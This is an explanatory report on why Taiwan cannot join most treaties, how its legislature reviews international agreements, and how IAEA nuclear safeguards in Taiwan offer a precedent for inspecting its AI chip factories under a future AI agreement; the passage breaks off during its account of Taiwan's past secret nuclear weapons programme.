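# Taiwan's exclusion from treaties, its legislature's review of agreements, and a future AI agreement

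## Why Taiwan cannot join most treaties, and why an AI agreement would need it

Taiwan is a self-governing island of about 23 million people whose government formally calls itself the Republic of China (ROC). Its factories make most of the world's most advanced computer chips, including those used to train AI systems. Yet Taiwan is not in the United Nations and cannot join most treaties. The People's Republic of China (PRC), which governs the mainland, has never controlled Taiwan but claims sovereignty over it and has spent decades trying to isolate it, according to *Taiwan and the International Community* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress.

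If governments ever agreed to limit or monitor the most powerful AI, their rules would have to cover chip factories in Taiwan, whose government could not sign the agreement. Taiwan has faced similar problems over nuclear material, human rights, ozone-destroying chemicals and trade, and has often found a way to take on a treaty's obligations without becoming a party. Its parliament, the Legislative Yuan, also reviews agreements and has sometimes stalled ones that Taiwan's negotiators had already signed.

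### Resolution 2758

The ROC governed all of China when it helped found the UN in 1945, and it held China's seat in the General Assembly and its permanent seat on the Security Council. It kept both after losing the civil war and retreating to Taiwan in 1949. For two decades the Assembly argued over which of the two rival governments should represent China.

By the autumn of 1971 most members favoured Beijing, and the United States tried two procedural defences. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *China’s Position Paper on the United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (2025), recounts both. One American draft would have made the ROC's removal an "important question", which under the UN Charter needs a two-thirds majority. The other would have seated the PRC and kept the ROC as well. The Assembly rejected the first and never voted on the second, because on 25 October it adopted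 Resolution 2758 by 76 votes to 35, with 17 abstentions. (Since abstentions do not count, 76 votes would have cleared two-thirds anyway, by two.)

The resolution is very short. UN Secretary-General U Thant sent its full text to the Security Council in *Letter dated 26 October 1971 from the Secretary-General* (1971). The resolution restores "all its rights" to the PRC, recognises the PRC's delegates as "the only legitimate representatives of China to the United Nations", and expels "the representatives of Chiang Kai-Shek", then the ROC's president, from the UN and all related organisations. It does not mention Taiwan or the Republic of China by name, and it does not specify China's borders.

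Beijing treats the omission as harmless. The ministry says the ROC government lost any authority to speak for China in 1949, so the Assembly could hardly have used its title in 1971. It concludes that the vote settled who represents the whole of China, including Taiwan. A ministry spokesperson repeated this position in September 2026, in Xinhua's *Taiwan has never been a country and will never be one* (2026), and added that the UN has only one seat for China.

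The United States disagrees with Beijing's reading of the resolution. The Congressional Research Service quotes a State Department spokesperson who said in March 2025 that it "does not preclude Taiwan's meaningful participation" in the UN system, and Congress has written into law its finding that the Assembly gave Beijing no right to represent Taiwan's people. Several parliaments, including those of Australia, Canada and the Netherlands, have passed motions challenging Beijing's reading. Taiwan's foreign ministry also rejects it and adds that only the island's elected government can represent Taiwan in international bodies, as 張 reported in *2758號決議隻字未提台灣! 外交部籲聯合國勿配合中國消滅中華民國* (2026).

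On the text alone, Washington and Taipei have the better argument, because the Assembly chose between two delegations for one seat and decided nothing about territory. Beijing's better evidence is what UN officials did afterwards. The Chinese ministry quotes opinions from the UN's Office of Legal Affairs that call Taiwan "a province of China with no separate status". The ministry selected these opinions, but they do describe how the Secretariat behaves, and the Secretariat receives the paperwork for hundreds of treaties. A motion in the Dutch parliament does not change how the Secretariat handles documents from Taipei.

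American support also has limits. The United States has taken no position on Taiwan's sovereignty since 1979, and in September 2025 the State Department confirmed that it does not believe Second World War documents settled the island's status (Taipei Times, 2025). Its statements on independence have changed. In February 2025 the State Department removed the phrase "we do not support Taiwan independence" from its Taiwan fact sheet, and it later took the sheet down (Brookings, 2026). In November 2026 China's state news agency reported that President Trump had told President Xi that the United States does not support Taiwan independence (Outlook India, *Trump Xi Taiwan*, 2026).

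### How a state joins a treaty, and where Taiwan gets stuck

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties codifies the ordinary procedure for joining a treaty. A state first signs, which usually commits it only to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. It then ratifies, formally consenting to be bound, typically after its parliament has approved. A state that never signed can often accede instead, with the same effect. The state deposits its ratification with the treaty's depositary, which keeps the official text and the list of parties. For many treaties, the depositary is the UN Secretary-General. The treaty enters into force once its own conditions are met, often a minimum number of deposits.

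Taiwan can complete the domestic steps of joining a treaty, because it has its own statute on concluding treaties and its legislature can approve a text whether or not any foreign government acknowledges it. It fails when it tries to deposit its ratification or accession. Tsai (2015) writes in *The Application of International Human Rights Law to Unrecognised Entities* that the ROC's existing signatures and ratifications were no longer recognized after Resolution 2758, and that its more recent attempts to ratify or accede to human rights treaties were unsuccessful.

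Most multilateral treaties are open only to states. Many UN treaties limit eligibility further, to members of the UN or its specialised agencies, parties to the statute of the International Court of Justice, and any other states the General Assembly invites. Taiwan is in none of these groups. Other treaties are open to "all states", but the Secretary-General follows the Assembly's practice in deciding what counts as a state.

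Whether Taiwan is a state is a separate argument. Hsieh (2021), in *The Republic of China’s Statehood and Taiwan’s Legal Status*, maintains that the ROC meets the four criteria in the Montevideo Convention of 1933: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to deal with other states. Under the declaratory theory of recognition, which Hsieh calls the predominant one, meeting these criteria is enough, because recognition only acknowledges a state that already exists. Under the constitutive theory, recognition is part of what makes a state, so the ROC falls short. Hsieh, who favours eventual reunification with the mainland under a "common roof", blames this on politics, mainly American and Chinese. A depositary can follow UN practice and send the document back without choosing between the theories.

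Beijing also objects to Taiwan's participation in international organisations. Taiwan attended the World Health Organization's annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016 with Beijing's assent, but the invitations stopped after Beijing objected. The International Civil Aviation Organization hosted Taiwan as a guest at its assembly in 2013 and has not invited it since. The Central American Parliament, which is not a UN body, expelled Taiwan in 2023 after 24 years as an observer and offered its place to the PRC. The Congressional Research Service describes all three cases, and in the first two Taiwan's access depended on Beijing's continued consent. Taiwan is a full member of a few organisations that do not require statehood, though, such as the World Trade Organization, under names other than "Taiwan".

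The only AI treaty opened for signature so far, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, has a similar barrier. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened it in September 2024 to its members, the European Union and the non-member states that helped draft it. Under Article 31, any other non-member must wait until the convention is in force and then be invited, which requires the unanimous consent of the existing parties. The candidate must also be a "State". Taiwan took no part in the drafting, and no member of the Council recognises the ROC. A single party that wanted to avoid a quarrel with Beijing could keep Taiwan out, even if the PRC had no vote.

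### Obligations from outside a treaty

A treaty that Taiwan cannot join does not bind it. Article 34 of the Vienna Convention sets out the general rule that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. Under Article 35, a third state takes on an obligation only if the parties meant to create one and the state expressly accepts it in writing. For rights, Article 36 presumes the third state's assent unless there is some sign to the contrary.

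Suppose the United States and China agreed that every factory making AI chips must report its output. Taiwan would have no obligation under that agreement. Article 35 would allow it to accept the duty in writing, but only if both parties intended the clause to work that way. Beijing would then be treating Taiwan as a third state, and it says Taiwan has never been a state. Beijing would more likely claim that its own ratification already covered the island as part of its territory, although that claim would give it no means of getting an inspector into a factory in Hsinchu.

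A unilateral declaration does not require Beijing's cooperation. The leading authority on such declarations is the International Court of Justice's two 1974 judgments in the *Nuclear Tests* cases, which Australia and New Zealand brought against France over its atmospheric tests in the South Pacific. While the cases were pending, the French president and ministers publicly announced that France would hold no more such tests after that year's series. The Court held that these statements bound France. A public declaration creates a legal obligation if the state making it intends to be bound. It can take almost any form, and nobody has to accept it or offer anything in exchange. The Court added that a statement limiting a state's own freedom of action should be read narrowly.

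For Taiwan this is attractive but uncertain. The Court was describing the declarations of states, so whether its reasoning applies may depend on whether Taiwan counts as one. Tsai lists unilateral declarations among the ways an unrecognised entity might express consent to a human rights treaty, alongside bilateral treaties and official participation with the existing parties' agreement. Tsai also notes that states hesitate to accept any of these methods, partly for fear of implying recognition. Even if a declaration by Taiwan were binding in principle, no government could sue over it at the Court, because only states can appear there. Such a promise is a form of unilateral adherence, which means undertaking to follow a treaty without being a party. Its practical force has to come from elsewhere, such as Taiwan's domestic law or a trading partner's response if Taiwan broke it.

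### Agreements through AIT and TECRO

Taiwan has a sturdier arrangement with the United States. Washington ended diplomatic relations with the ROC on 1 January 1979 to recognise the PRC, and Congress responded with the Taiwan Relations Act, which gives unofficial relations a basis in American law. Under the Act, the United States deals with Taiwan through the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT). The Congressional Research Service describes AIT as a nonprofit corporation under contract to the State Department, whose staff includes US government personnel and which performs many of the functions of an embassy. Taiwan's counterpart in Washington is the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO).

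When the two governments want an agreement, these two offices sign it. Section 6 of the Act directs the president and federal agencies to use AIT for any agreement relating to Taiwan that they have authority to make. The departments that will carry out the work then act as the offices' designated representatives, so neither government has to sign in its own name. The Act also requires the Secretary of State to send the texts of AIT's agreements to Congress, so they are not secret or informal understandings. Under Section 4, American laws that refer to foreign countries or governments also apply to Taiwan, and treaties in force between the United States and the ROC at the end of 1978 continue unless lawfully terminated.

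An AI agreement could use this channel without new legislation on Taiwan's status. The United States would join the main treaty, and AIT and TECRO would sign a matching agreement in which Taiwan promised to apply the same rules. But Taiwan would make that promise only to the United States, so China, or any other party to the main treaty, would have to rely on the United States to enforce it.

### Why the factories matter

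AI developers need some of the most advanced logic chips available, which perform calculations rather than store data. About 90 percent of these chips are made in Taiwan, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the only company making them there, so its share of world production, which also includes the output of its Arizona plant, should be at least as large. Only one of the six factories TSMC planned in Arizona was operating when Stimson published its analysis in May 2026, and Stimson expected the United States to keep relying on Taiwan for most of its supply.

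Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of these chips. Anyone who wants to cap the size of training runs, or merely to know who could carry out a large one, has to know where the chips are. The easiest place to start counting is the factory. American companies such as Nvidia design the chips, but TSMC makes them and knows how many wafers it has processed for each customer. A register that started later in the supply chain would miss any chips already diverted. Factories would also have to implement any limit on production and any requirement for built-in monitoring hardware, which is hard to add to a finished chip.

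An AI agreement could also apply pressure outside Taiwan. Inspectors could visit data centres, and the Netherlands has leverage because the Dutch company ASML supplies the lithography machines that TSMC needs to make its most advanced chips. Rules for TSMC would not affect chips already sold or chips that China makes for itself, though US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks Chinese producers "are probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An agreement could start with measures outside Taiwan, but most of the new chip supply would remain beyond its direct reach until Taiwan made a commitment.

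As of December 2026, no binding international agreement limits AI development. The Council of Europe's convention deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit the size or capability of models. The United States and China have talked more than before. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that at a summit in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That agreement covers the use of AI, not its development. At the same summit, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami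 in mid-December.

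## How the Legislative Yuan approves agreements with other countries

Any promise Taiwan makes about its chip factories would probably need a vote in the Legislative Yuan. Under the constitution, the president concludes treaties, the Executive Yuan (the cabinet) agrees to them at a meeting, and the Legislative Yuan debates and approves them. But the constitution does not define "treaty", and for decades the cabinet largely decided which agreements went to a vote.

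The definition is unusually important in Taiwan because governments that do not recognise the ROC tend to avoid signing anything called a treaty with it. Justice Chang Teh-sheng cited press reports that Taiwan had signed 5 treaties and 256 agreements over the previous five years, 168 of them with countries that had no diplomatic relations with it. His opinion is printed in *司法院釋字第三二九號解釋* (1993), published by the Judicial Yuan, Taiwan's highest judicial body. If only texts called treaties had needed approval, the legislature would have voted on just the five treaties.

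### The Singapore agreements and Interpretation No. 329

The dispute Chang wrote about began with Taiwan's dealings with the mainland. In 1991 each side set up a semi-official body so that they could negotiate without recognising each other. Their chairmen, Koo Chen-fu for Taiwan and Wang Daohan for the mainland, met in Singapore in April 1993 and signed four agreements. The first dealt with checking notarised documents, the second with tracing lost registered mail, and the third with setting up regular contacts. The fourth recorded what the talks had agreed.

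The Executive Yuan meant to send the four texts to the legislature only for the record. Legislators from both the ruling party and the opposition demanded a vote, and 84 of them petitioned the Judicial Yuan's constitutional judges.

(A background note in the Judicial Yuan's *J.Y. Interpretation No. 329* (1993), the current English version of the ruling, dates the Singapore agreements to 1992. That is a mistake. The petition gives 27–29 April 1993, and Taiwan's Presidential Office's *President Ma attends event marking 23rd anniversary of Koo-Wang Talks* (2016) also has them in April 1993. The two bodies did meet in October 1992, but in Hong Kong.)

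The petitioners also had an older complaint, that the cabinet had never really complied with resolutions in 1948, 1990 and 1992 in which the legislature had asked to see more agreements. In more than forty years, the cabinet had sent only two agreements for review, one on the status of American forces in Taiwan and one with AIT on copyright. The foreign ministry's own rules, issued in February 1992, required agencies to send ordinary agreements to the legislature after they had taken effect, but not if they involved state secrets or diplomatic concerns.

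In Interpretation No. 329, issued on 24 December 1993, Taiwan's constitutional judges defined a treaty as a written international agreement between the ROC and another state or an international organisation. The definition covers agreements titled "treaty" or "convention", as well as those with other titles if they have legal effect and directly involve important national matters or people's rights and duties. It also covers agreements that authorised institutions sign for their governments, so an agreement between AIT and TECRO can be a treaty under Taiwan's constitutional law.

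Texts called treaties or conventions, and agreements with ratification clauses, must go to the legislature for approval. Other international written agreements must go too, with three exceptions:

- A statute has already authorised the government to make the agreement.
- The Legislative Yuan consented before the government signed.
- The content is the same as domestic law, for instance because it repeats an existing statute.

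(Anyone working in English should avoid the older translation, the Judicial Yuan's *J. Y. Interpretation No.329* (1993), which leaves out the third exception. The Chinese original has it.)

Four of the fifteen justices wrote dissents. Chang's partial dissent made the best point against the third exception, that an agreement's effect at home is separate from its effect abroad. A legislature can repeal an ordinary statute at any time, but if the government has promised another country to keep the same rule, repeal breaks a promise that legislators may never have voted on. Justice Lee Chung-sheng thought the court should not have ruled at all, because treaties are political questions. A month earlier, the same justices had refused on the same grounds to define the ROC's territory.

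The judges did not decide whether the legislature should vote on the four Singapore agreements, because they said agreements with the mainland were not "international written agreements" in the sense of the ruling. Chang complained, with reason, that this did nothing to resolve the actual dispute. The lack of clear rules for cross-strait agreements was one cause of the student occupation of the legislature in 2014. A 2019 amendment covers one kind, political accords, which now need both the legislature's approval and a national referendum, according to Focus Taiwan. The ordinary treaty rules would apply to an AI agreement signed with Washington, but not to one signed directly with Beijing's negotiating body.

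### What counts as a treaty

The legislature took until 2015 to put the treaty rules into a statute, the Conclusion of Treaties Act. The text, in Taiwan's Presidential Office's *條約締結法* (2015), runs to twenty short articles. It applies to central government agencies and to the bodies they authorise, such as TECRO. Under Article 3, a written international agreement is a treaty if it meets any one of five tests:

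1. It has the title "treaty" or "convention".
2. It has a clause on ratification, acceptance, approval or accession.
3. Its content involves people's rights and duties.
4. Its content involves important national matters such as defence, foreign affairs, public finance or economic interests.
5. Its content is inconsistent with domestic law, or would require a change to it.

The Act calls any other binding written agreement an "agreement" and applies lighter requirements to it. The Act's tests are a little broader than the 1993 ruling's. The ruling covered texts with lesser titles only if they "directly" involved national matters or people's rights, and the Act omits "directly".

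Suppose an AI agreement contained this clause: "Each participant shall ensure that every factory in its territory that makes AI chips admits inspectors within 48 hours of a request and shows them its production records."

The first two tests depend on drafting. Negotiators could avoid meeting either by calling the text a memorandum and having it take effect on signature, with no ratification clause. It would still meet the third, because TSMC would have to admit people it could otherwise turn away and show them records it would rather keep private. A lawyer might object that a company is not "people", but the fourth test is clearer. Semiconductors account for almost 40 percent of Taiwan's exports, according to Peng, Chen and Yang (2025), in *National Implementation of International Economic Law*, and a right for outsiders to inspect the factories plainly involves the country's economic interests.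 The clause would probably meet the fifth test as well, unless Taiwanese law already gave inspectors the power to enter and penalised a company that refused. Meeting one test is enough to require the legislature's review, so changing the title would not exempt the clause.

When it is unclear what kind of text an agreement is, the foreign ministry decides first, together with the justice ministry and the agency in charge, under Article 18. Peng, Chen and Yang write that agencies have wide discretion over which procedure to use, subject to the Legislative Yuan's confirmation, although the Act does not mention this confirmation. If the agencies and the Legislative Yuan disagreed, the Constitutional Court could rule, as its predecessor did in 1993. The court's authority is less secure now. Seven of its fifteen seats fell vacant in October 2024. In December 2025 the Kuomintang (KMT), the main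 opposition party, called one of its rulings illegal, arguing that the law requires at least six justices for a session, the Taipei Times reported. The losing side in a dispute over an AI agreement might raise the same objection.

### From negotiation to a vote

The foreign ministry normally leads negotiations, but another agency can lead if the subject is technical and either the foreign ministry or the Executive Yuan agrees. Article 6 allows, but does not require, the lead agency to brief the legislature and its committees during the talks on its aims, its principles and the points likely to cause trouble. Peng, Chen and Yang say such briefings often happen in talks on economic agreements. An early briefing on a factory inspection clause would be prudent, because legislators would otherwise first see the clause when changing it would mean renegotiating with the other side.

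Once the negotiators have a text, the Executive Yuan must normally approve it before anyone signs. Under Article 8, the lead agency has 30 days from signature to submit a treaty to the Executive Yuan, which sends it to the Legislative Yuan for approval. The same rule applies when Taiwan wants to accede to an existing treaty. Under Article 14, supplementary protocols, annexes and agreed minutes go to the legislature with the main text, so the government could not withhold an AI agreement's inspection procedures by putting them in a technical annex.

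The 30-day deadline applies only to the agency. The Act sets no deadline for the Executive Yuan to forward the text or for the Legislative Yuan to vote on it. Legislators who dislike an agreement can therefore leave it without a vote instead of rejecting it.

Article 8 also keeps the three exceptions from 1993. A treaty does not need a vote if a statute authorised it, the legislature consented in advance, or its content matches domestic law. Its title must also not contain "treaty" or "convention", and it must have no ratification clause. The agency then reports the signed text to the Executive Yuan for its records. After the text takes effect, the president formally publishes it as law and the legislature receives a copy for reference.

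The legislature can stop an agreement that needs its approval, but one that the government submits for reference is already in force by the time legislators receive it. They can still complain, question ministers or pass a new law, though the government has already made its promise to the other country.

The government could use the exceptions to handle the inspection clause. It could first ask the legislature for a statute that opened chip factories to inspectors on 48 hours' notice, then sign a matching agreement with the United States and submit it to the legislature only for reference. Legislators would still have to vote on the statute, but they would do so before the agreement was signed, so American negotiators would know in advance what Taiwan could deliver. Chang's objection would have some force here. Legislators who voted for a domestic inspection law, perhaps expecting to revise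 it after a year, could find that they had also fixed Taiwan's obligations to Washington. The government would be more candid if it asked for a statute that expressly authorised it to make the agreement.

Article 12 covers lesser agreements, those that meet none of the Article 3 tests. The agency reports them to the Executive Yuan within 30 days of signature and sends them to the legislature for reference once they are in force. It can withhold them if they contain state secrets or raise diplomatic concerns serious enough to affect national security or interests. The 1993 petitioners had objected to a similar rule, arguing that legislators could protect secrets by meeting behind closed doors. The Act adopted their solution for treaties. Under Article 9, the Executive Yuan marks the level of secrecy on a sensitive treaty, and the legislature considers it in a secret session. This could suit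 an inspection agreement with details of TSMC's production lines in an annex, although a secret vote on foreign access to the country's most valuable factories would be hard to defend in public.

The legislature's options depend on how many parties an agreement has. It can vote to add reservations to a multilateral treaty unless the treaty forbids them. A reservation excludes or changes the effect of particular provisions for the state that makes it. The legislature might, for example, accept inspections but refuse to let inspectors copy customer records. If the depositary refused Taiwan's ratification, it would probably also refuse the attached reservation, which would then limit only what Taiwan did under its own law.

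The legislature can amend a bilateral treaty, but the lead agency must then renegotiate it with the other side. Changing even one sentence of an AIT–TECRO agreement would therefore reopen talks with Washington. If the legislature rejects a treaty, the agency must tell the other side immediately.

Approval takes a simple majority, and a treaty does not need the three readings that statutes and budgets do, so a government with a majority could get an agreement through quickly. The present government lacks one. The KMT and the smaller Taiwan People's Party together outnumber the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) and control what reaches the floor. In July 2026 they blocked debate on even a symbolic motion, voting down a DPP proposal to put a condemnation of a new Chinese law on "ethnic unity" on the agenda, according to CNA's *綠提案譴責中國民族團結法遭藍白否決 未列案討論* (2026). An agreement that put real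 burdens on TSMC would need at least some opposition support.

### Promulgation without deposit

After the vote, Article 11 governs how a treaty becomes law. If the treaty has a ratification clause, the president issues an instrument of ratification, and Taiwan exchanges it with the other party or deposits it with the depositary. Once the treaty takes effect, the president promulgates it. It has legal force in Taiwan from the effective date the president announces, and it ranks as an ordinary statute, below the constitution.

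For most multilateral treaties, this sequence fails at the deposit step. Article 11 therefore allows the agency to ask the president, through the Executive Yuan, to promulgate a treaty directly if special circumstances make exchange or deposit impossible.

*The Taiwan Constitutional Court's Evolving Engagement with International Law* (Chen, 2025) describes this as a more systematic way to give treaties domestic force, which Taiwan had been doing one treaty at a time. In 2009 the UN Secretariat refused Taiwan's ratifications of two human rights covenants, and the legislature passed a special law to give the covenants domestic force. It did the same for several later treaties. Under Article 11, legislative approval followed by promulgation should be enough without a special law.

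The exception in Article 11 refers only to legal force inside Taiwan and has no effect elsewhere. Under Article 16 of the Vienna Convention, an instrument of ratification normally establishes a state's consent to be bound only when the state exchanges it, deposits it or, if the parties have agreed to this, notifies them of it. This rule applies to every state. Taiwan's legislature can excuse its own president from completing the deposit, but it cannot waive a condition that other states wrote into their treaty.

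Taiwan's Constitutional Court has also treated a treaty's domestic force as separate from whether Taiwan is a party to it. In a 2022 judgment that Chen discusses, the court described Taiwan as a non-contracting state to the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child but still applied the convention as domestic law. A special law gave the convention its domestic force in that case, but promulgation under Article 11 would likewise bind Taiwan under its own law without making it a party to the treaty.

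If the inspection clause were part of a multilateral AI treaty that the Legislative Yuan approved and the president promulgated, Taiwan's government would have a basis in domestic law for requiring TSMC to admit inspectors. This would be true even if the depositary returned Taiwan's papers and so kept it from becoming a party. The government would probably still need detailed rules, because a clause that begins "each participant shall ensure" sets a goal for governments but does not specify who the inspectors are, what they may copy or what happens to a company that refuses them.

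As a non-party, though, Taiwan could not require the treaty's inspectorate to send anyone to Hsinchu, and it would have no vote on inspection procedures or right to see what inspectors found in other countries' factories. Changes to the treaty would not apply to Taiwan automatically either. AI chips improve quickly, so the members might well revise their definition of an AI chip every year or two. Under Article 16 of the Conclusion of Treaties Act, amending a treaty follows the same procedure as concluding one. Unless one of the exceptions applied, each new definition would have to go back to the Legislative Yuan, and TSMC's legal duties would follow the old definition until legislators voted.

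## Nuclear inspections in Taiwan under an agreement with the United States

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has applied safeguards to nuclear energy in Taiwan since the 1960s. Under safeguards, a government keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors check the accounts against the material itself to make sure that none has gone into weapons. The ROC lost its place in the IAEA in 1971, the year it lost its UN seat, but the inspections continued because the United States is also a party to the agreement behind them. This is the closest precedent for inspecting chip factories, but its record is mixed because Taiwan ran a secret nuclear weapons programme for about two decades while the inspectors were visiting.

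### A ratification that Beijing calls illegal

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) lets the five states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons. All other members promise not to acquire any and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The ROC signed the treaty in Washington on 1 July 1968, the day it opened for signature, and deposited its ratification there on 27 January 1970.

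The deposit succeeded because it came 21 months before Resolution 2758 and because the NPT's depositaries are the American, British and Soviet (now Russian) governments, not the UN Secretary-General. In 1970, Washington recognised the ROC as the government of China.

The PRC joined only in March 1992. In its instrument of accession, it declared Taiwan's signature and ratification "illegal and null and void". The US government's list of parties, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2003), has one entry for China, with the PRC's date of accession. The ROC appears in an endnote, which records that the authorities on Taiwan say they will continue to abide by the treaty and that the United States "regards them as bound by its obligations".

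Washington has used this formula for other treaties. A page from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, reproduces an American note in almost the same words about the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. In January 2014, the White House applied the formula to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has the same three depositaries as the NPT, in papers it sent to Congress with a new nuclear agreement. The ROC ratified that convention in 1972, after it had left the UN, so having a friendly depositary apparently mattered more than ratifying before it left. But Washington still recognised the ROC in 1972. Now that it recognises the PRC, making the United States the depositary of an AI treaty might not be enough to let Taiwan join.

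The formula relies on a ratification that Washington accepted at the time and on Taipei's promises since, without describing Taiwan as a party or a state. If the PRC's accession covered Taiwan as part of China, as Beijing maintains, the island belongs to a nuclear-weapon state, which the NPT does not require to accept safeguards. Washington avoids this gap by holding Taiwan to the obligations of a non-nuclear-weapon state.

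Even in the American view, ratifying the NPT did not give the IAEA a right to inspect all nuclear material in Taiwan. Each non-nuclear-weapon state has to negotiate a separate agreement with the agency for that, and the ROC had not concluded one before it lost its seat. A State Department assessment in the White House papers found that Taiwan therefore had "no apparent legal obligation" to accept full coverage, apart from its own view of its duties under the NPT. Taiwan had only two narrower agreements with the IAEA, from 1969 and 1971.

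### The agreements of 1969 and 1971

The 1969 agreement covered one site, a research reactor that Taiwan was buying from Canada. The IAEA published the inspection terms in *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement* (1969; INFCIRC/133). The ROC promised not to use the reactor, its material, or any plutonium it produced to further any military purpose. This was a sensible precaution, because India took the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, from a reactor of a similar Canadian design.

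The 1971 agreement, INFCIRC/158, has three parties: the IAEA, the ROC and the United States. Its text is in the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972). Under a cooperation agreement of 1955, the United States supplied nuclear goods to Taiwan and had the right to inspect them. It transferred that work to the IAEA in 1964, and the 1971 agreement replaced the one made then. (Nuclear Safety Commission's *IAEA*, a web page by Taiwan's nuclear regulator, dates INFCIRC/158 itself to 1964, which confuses it with its predecessor.)

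The three parties signed the agreement in Vienna on 6 December 1971, six weeks after the UN vote. The IAEA's Board of Governors had approved the request in February, when the ROC still held China's seat. The agreement took effect on signature, so Taiwan did not need to deposit a ratification.

In Section 2, the ROC promised not to use anything on its inventory "in such a way as to further any military purpose". This is broader than the NPT's ban, which covers nuclear explosives but not other military uses, such as submarine reactors. The United States made a similar promise, mainly about nuclear material returned to it from Taiwan.

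Everything else depends on the inventory, a list that the IAEA keeps of the items under safeguards. A shipment of American uranium fuel to a power station in Taiwan would go through these steps:

1. The two governments jointly notify the IAEA, normally within two weeks of the fuel's arrival, and report its composition, quantity, sender and recipient.
2. Within 30 days the IAEA replies either that the fuel is on the inventory or that it cannot apply safeguards to it.
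3. The reactor goes on the inventory too for as long as it contains the fuel, whoever built it.
4. As the reactor runs, some of the uranium turns into plutonium. Taiwan must report the plutonium, but safeguards apply from the moment it exists. If the parties disagree about the amount, the IAEA's figure stands until they settle the matter.
5. Taiwan cannot move the spent fuel to a building new to the inventory until the IAEA has accepted that building, and it cannot send the fuel abroad unless acceptable safeguards will apply there.

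The inventory therefore grows without anyone renegotiating the agreement. One delivery of fuel adds the reactor that uses it, then the plutonium the reactor produces, and then any plant that handles the plutonium.

Inspectors can ask for records and reports and make initial and routine inspections. They must normally give notice, but Section 24 waives this for facilities and material they can access at all times. The ROC must also give them the IAEA's usual privileges and immunities. If a dispute goes to arbitration and one side fails to name an arbitrator, the other can still ask the president of the International Court of Justice to name one, even though Taiwan can no longer bring a case in that court.

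Section 6 suspends the American right to inspect an item while the item is on Taiwan's inventory. Under Section 7, if the IAEA's board finds that the agency can no longer ensure that an item is free of military use, the item automatically comes off the inventory and the American right resumes. The United States can then ask the IAEA for whatever information it has about the item, to help it use its rights effectively, but the agency may decline.

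If Taiwan broke the agreement, the IAEA's board would first tell it to correct the breach. If Taiwan failed to do so within a reasonable time, the board could impose the penalties in the agency's statute, which include cutting off assistance, demanding the return of materials the agency had provided, and suspending a member's rights. Suspension would not affect Taiwan, because it was no longer a member. The United States could do more harm by stopping its fuel deliveries.

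The 1971 inspection agreement between the IAEA, the United States and Taiwan lasts as long as the American cooperation agreement with Taiwan, or any agreement that replaces it, although any of the three parties can leave on six months' notice. The United States and Taiwan signed a new cooperation agreement in 1972, and the Taiwan Relations Act kept this and the 1971 agreement in force after the United States recognised the People's Republic of China. The IAEA's authority to inspect most of Taiwan's nuclear sites therefore depends on the cooperation agreement, to which the IAEA is not a party.

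### Counting everything as American

The terms of the 1971 agreement covered only American supplies and what Taiwan made with them. Canada, Germany and Japan could not easily sell nuclear equipment to Taiwan, because their exports had to be under safeguards and they had no agreement with Taiwan that provided any.

With US consent, the IAEA could list a foreign supplier's goods on its inventory as though they had come from the United States, even if they never entered American territory. Inspectors could thus treat a German pump shipped directly to Taiwan as American. The State Department assessment lists seven countries with such arrangements: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

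According to the assessment, the US government had decided more than thirty years earlier not to use its non-proliferation conditions to create a monopoly on sales to Taiwan. It also did not want foreign companies to use an American arrangement to undercut American companies, so it set conditions on the foreign companies' sales.

Taiwan accepted that all nuclear material, equipment and facilities on the island would count as American, whatever their origin. This gave the IAEA practically the same coverage as it has in an ordinary non-nuclear-weapon state. The State Department called this "de facto full scope safeguards", because the full coverage came from Taiwan's acceptance rather than a treaty.

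Every participant gained from the fiction. Suppliers met their legal requirements without signing anything with Taipei, Taiwan could buy from more than one country, and the IAEA did not have to decide whether Taiwan was a state. But because the United States had to agree to every addition, it also gained a veto over Taiwan's nuclear trade.

### The secret weapons programme

While it accepted these inspections, Taiwan's government was also seeking the ability to build a nuclear bomb. The Federation of American Scientists' *Taiwan* places the start of the programme after China's first nuclear test, in October 1964. The military's Chungshan Institute drew up a plan, the Hsin Chu Program, to buy a heavy-water reactor, a heavy-water production plant and a plant to separate plutonium from spent fuel. Taiwan's civilian Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER) shared a site and a security perimeter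 with the military institute.

American officials knew of the effort by June 1966, the date of the earliest declassified US document that mentions it, according to Thinking Taiwan's *Taiwan’s Nuclear History*. The ROC nevertheless signed the NPT two years later and then ratified it. Work on the Canadian research reactor at INER began in September 1969, a month before the government promised the IAEA that the reactor would serve no military purpose.

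The reactor became the centre of the weapons effort. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, says that Taipei used civilian projects as cover and set out to shorten the time it would need to build a weapon once it decided to. By the mid-1980s, the aim was to be within three to six months of a weapon, according to the publisher's summary of Albright and Stricker's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*. A government with this aim can leave the spent fuel in place, under safeguards and in view of the inspectors' cameras, while it learns how to separate the plutonium and prepares a place to do it.

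Washington's pressure in the 1970s is well documented. Burr (2007), in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, a collection of declassified papers, describes three rounds of it:

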